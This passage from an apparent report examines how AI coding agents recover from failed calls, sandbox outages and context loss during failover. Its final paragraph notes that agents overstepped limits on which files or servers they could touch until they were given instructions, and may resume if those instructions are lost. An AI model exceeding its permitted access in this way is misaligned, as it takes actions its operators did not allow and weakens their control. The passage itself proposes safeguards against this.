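The close fit proves little, because Yang chose p₁ to match the result. Differences in task difficulty, the other explanation mentioned earlier, fit the result equally well. If the agent always solved 73% of the tasks and had an 11.3% chance on each attempt at the other 27%, however often it had failed, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, with no contamination.

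Later experiments have had mixed results. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and that the wording of the failed call causes this, not the error message. Clearing the context, which Yang recommends, would remove the failed call but also the explanation of what went wrong. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent fixing real Python bugs did better when it could see its earlier attempt. The paper's figures imply that about 39% of those retries succeeded, compared with about 30% of retries from a clean start. The difference arose mainly because agents starting afresh more often finished without editing any code.

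A brief outage may do less damage than a failed attempt, because a call that never ran produces no wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a coding agent's sandbox failed for two calls and then recovered. The agent carried on successfully in all 102 runs, even without automatic retries. These studies count mistakes and unfinished tasks, so they don't show whether an agent also becomes more likely to do something dangerous.

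Losing context may be more dangerous than keeping a failed attempt in it. A backup model that receives only the last message, as in the failover experiment described earlier, would lose any earlier instruction about which files or servers the agent may touch. Agents stopped overstepping when researchers gave them such an instruction, so an agent that loses it partway through a task could well start again. Operators can guard against this by resending these instructions with every failover and enforcing the most important limits outside the conversation.
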